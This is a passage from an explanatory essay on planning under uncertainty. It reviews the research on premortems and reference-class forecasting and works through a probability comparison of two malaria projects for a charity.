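In step 3, the staff start from today and ask what would probably happen after each event in the story if they didn't know how it ended. Once donors have paid for the vaccine, health teams might deliver it to nearly everyone. They might instead spend the year on a measles outbreak, or the ministry might send the first doses to a district with more cases. If the story's next event is only one of several likely outcomes, the staff should lower the probability they gave it.

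The staff should also ask whether the later steps would still happen without an earlier one. Every district that ended malaria may have held a launch ceremony with the health minister, but if deleting the ceremony changes nothing later in the story, the ceremony doesn't belong in the budget. Tierney's plan for Iraq included elections because stable democracies have them, and it needed this check.

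No experiment has tested this step directly. The studies of planning direction had people plan either forward or backward, so they can't show whether doing both helps. Wiese and colleagues report that asking people for a detailed, concrete plan sometimes made their predictions even more optimistic. Splitting a task into parts has had mixed results, and it seems to help less when the task is far in the future, as it would be for a charity with a ten-year goal. A planner checking forward therefore has to look for other things that could happen, since adding detail to the expected path may increase the optimism.

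### The premortem

A *premortem* is an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Klein (2007) describes the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem*. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

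Klein's main argument is that a premortem brings out concerns people have kept to themselves. On a project to provide new software for military air planners, one team member said nothing during a long opening meeting. In the premortem, he pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the charity's premortem, a nurse might say that nobody will keep records on tablets in villages without electricity. She may have known this all along, but saying so earlier would have sounded like a complaint about a colleague's idea.

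### Thirty percent more of what?

Articles on the premortem often repeat Klein's statement that people become 30 percent better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine it has already happened. He attributed the figure to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment showed only that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so their results don't support the word "correctly". The extra reasons might include the one that would make the project fail, or they might add nothing useful.

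The finding should also apply to success. If certainty makes people produce more reasons, a workshop that takes success for granted should produce more reasons why the plan worked.

### Lower confidence

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem. Others critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only the cons, or did none of these. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

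A drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The students judged a plan on paper, so nobody can tell which group's confidence was most accurate. In support theory's terms, a premortem unpacks failure into specific causes but leaves success undivided, which should lower people's confidence in good plans as well as bad ones. That makes it a reasonable correction for a team that has just spent a day imagining success, but a poor way to estimate a probability.

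Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagined failure with imagined success. Their 53 students read a message giving them five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach, and rated their confidence that the plan would work. Those who imagined complete failure lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task, and the last two groups did not differ. This is a little evidence against the idea that imagining success inflates confidence, but with fewer than twenty students per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

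### Better lists, and then what?

The best evidence that premortems produce good reasons, and not just more of them, is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes. They were also more likely to spot the rare, serious problems that planners had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. However, the experiment was small, with only about twenty teams.

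Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reviews a similar experiment in which 111 auditors looked for signs that a client might be committing fraud. Again, the auditors named more risks, and the risks were of higher quality, with the premortem than with brainstorming.

People often list problems and remedies but don't change their plans. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams who each spent a year making a computer game. In their premortems, the teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, but few teams scaled their games back.

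*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), a much larger project, found the same gap between thinking and acting. In four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it did not make them more likely to act, for example by looking for information or changing their prediction. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck.

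Listing causes outside the charity's control, such as a dry year or a change of minister, can be useful because planners can prepare hedging actions for them. But staff who list only such causes will miss the ones they could prevent, so it seems sensible to ask everyone for at least one reason that would be the charity's own fault. Each reason on the final list should lead to a change in the plan or a written decision to accept the risk. Nobody has tested either rule, but both address failures that researchers have seen.

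Few experiments have measured whether people do better after considering how a plan might fail. In one field test, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a premortem in half and a standard military check of the plan in the rest. They committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students became less overconfident, and less prone to the planning fallacy, after listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not reproduce those effects in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

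Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested an exercise partway between a premortem and a success story. Before starting on a set of puzzles, some teams of three discussed what they expected, what result they wanted, what could help, what could get in the way, and what they would do. The results, from 119 teams, suggest that the discussion improved performance. The other teams held no such discussion, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of picturing the result, naming the obstacles and making a plan.

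Nobody seems to have shown that a premortem makes a long project more likely to reach its goal. But it takes less than an hour, so the charity should probably hold one anyway, while the staff are still willing to change the plan.

### How similar efforts turned out

In *reference-class forecasting*, planners base their forecast on what happened to similar projects instead of on the details of their own plan. Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost 100 million dollars and finds records of twenty earlier lines. Sixteen of them cost no more than 1.5 times their original estimate, and the other four cost more. If the city will accept a one-in-five chance of going over budget, it should budget 150 million. The planners don't have to imagine what might go wrong, because the final costs of the earlier lines already reflect the problems those projects had. *From Nobel Prize to project management*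 describes the method's first practical use, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

Britain has required reference-class forecasts for major projects since 2003. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Jung Eun Park studied 107 major projects and found that the average cost overrun fell after the change. This is better evidence than exists for any other step, because it concerns real projects and real money. But an overrun is the gap between the estimate and the final cost, so a government can reduce it by raising the estimate without building anything more cheaply. The forecasts may have become more realistic while the projects stayed the same. Even then, a realistic forecast is very useful to someone deciding whether to begin a project.

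The method also works for small tasks. Wiese and colleagues note that when researchers prompted people to base their predictions on how long earlier tasks had taken, the predictions lost their optimistic bias.

One or two familiar examples are a poor substitute for a full set of records. Collins reports in *The outside view* that Lovallo and colleagues found in 2012 that private equity investors did better with a broad comparison than with a few analogies they already knew. The charity's director may remember one district that ended malaria, probably because it succeeded and somebody wrote a book about it.

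Reference class forecasting still requires someone to judge which past projects are similar, although *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) describes it as bypassing human judgment. An official who wants a project approved can choose past projects that make the forecast look favorable. Even an honest choice can produce a bad forecast, as illustrated by the case study *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation: The inaccuracy of reference class forecasting*.

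The most serious limit is that there may be no similar cases. Wiese and colleagues consider it relatively rare for planners to have a comparable class of projects readily available. The charity can look up how often districts like its own have ended transmission within ten years and how often health workers there stayed in their jobs, but it has no past cases for a kind of malaria vaccine that nobody has yet developed. For the vaccine, the staff can use a broader class, such as all vaccines that reached the same stage of testing, though it fits less well. The more novel a step is, the more they have to rely on the weaker checks.

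### The charity's sum, with a reserve

By step 6, the staff have seven paths with rough probabilities, and they know their list is probably incomplete. Suppose they reserve a probability of 0.10 for paths nobody has thought of, and judge that B would make those paths 15 percent more likely too.

| Added to the chance of success | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven listed paths | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| With the reserve | 0.041 | 0.091 |
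| With the reserve, if the vaccine trial fails | 0 | 0.060 |

The last row matters more than the size of the reserve. If the trial fails, all the money spent on A will be wasted, whereas B will keep about two-thirds of its value.

The probabilities of all the paths now add up to 0.61. Suppose the records show that only a quarter of similar districts ended malaria within ten years, and the staff have no reason to think theirs is special. They should then scale their figures down. Shrinking every path by the same proportion reduces A to 0.017 and B to 0.038. This keeps the options in the same order, with B still more than twice as good, but it can affect whether either is worth doing. With the chance of success this low, the lives that B's health workers save by treating fevers may be a better reason to fund it than the hope of ending malaria.

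So what would have to be true for A to be the better choice? A higher probability for the vaccine path is not enough. A adds 20 percent of that path's probability and B adds 15 percent of everything, so with 0.40 on the other paths, the vaccine path would need a probability of 1.2. The staff would have to be wrong about what the projects do, in one of these ways:

- A is much more effective than they think. It would have to make the vaccine path 44 percent more likely instead of 20. In terms of the story's third step, it would have to raise the chance of reaching nearly everyone from 60 percent to about 87, where the staff expect 72.
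- B is much less effective, and makes each path less than about 7 percent more likely.
- B does nothing for the vaccine path, and that path has a probability above 0.30.

The third is the one to worry about. If good conditions help every step of the vaccine story, its true probability could be 0.42. If the vaccinators also have no use for B's case records, A adds 0.084 and B adds 0.060. The two errors together would reverse the choice, though neither would alone. The staff can check one of them this week by asking the people who would run the vaccinations whether the records would help.

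### Deciding in advance when to change course

Step 7 turns the signposts into instructions, each with a date and a consequence, because an instruction like "Monitor progress on the vaccine" commits nobody to anything. A better instruction is "If the trial has not shown reduced transmission by the end of year three, we stop spending on cold storage." It can be right or wrong, and the staff can agree to it now, before anyone's job depends on the trial's result.

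There is hardly any direct evidence that this works, though there is a little about timing. Dickinson describes a 1988 field study in which Connie Gersick followed eight project groups. She found that each group settled into a routine at its first meeting, then changed its approach markedly around the midpoint, when people noticed how much time had gone. They were unusually open to outside suggestions then and much less so afterwards. Dickinson therefore proposes a "midmortem", a second premortem halfway through, although the support for it consists of comments from 14 business students. For the charity, halfway is year five, which is late to discover that the vaccine has failed, so it makes sense to hold reviews when the signposts are due as well.

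Some signs should lead the charity to move money toward A. Suppose the vaccine passes its trial, the government approves it and donors agree to pay. The first two steps of the story have then happened, and the vaccine path's probability rises from 0.21 to 0.42. If the other paths are as likely as before, B now adds 0.123 and A adds 0.084. B is still ahead, but to overtake it, A would now have to raise the chance of reaching nearly everyone from 60 percent to about 78 percent, instead of 87. If the ministry then reports that it has vaccinators and doses but no cold storage, A could well achieve that increase, and the charity should be ready to switch.
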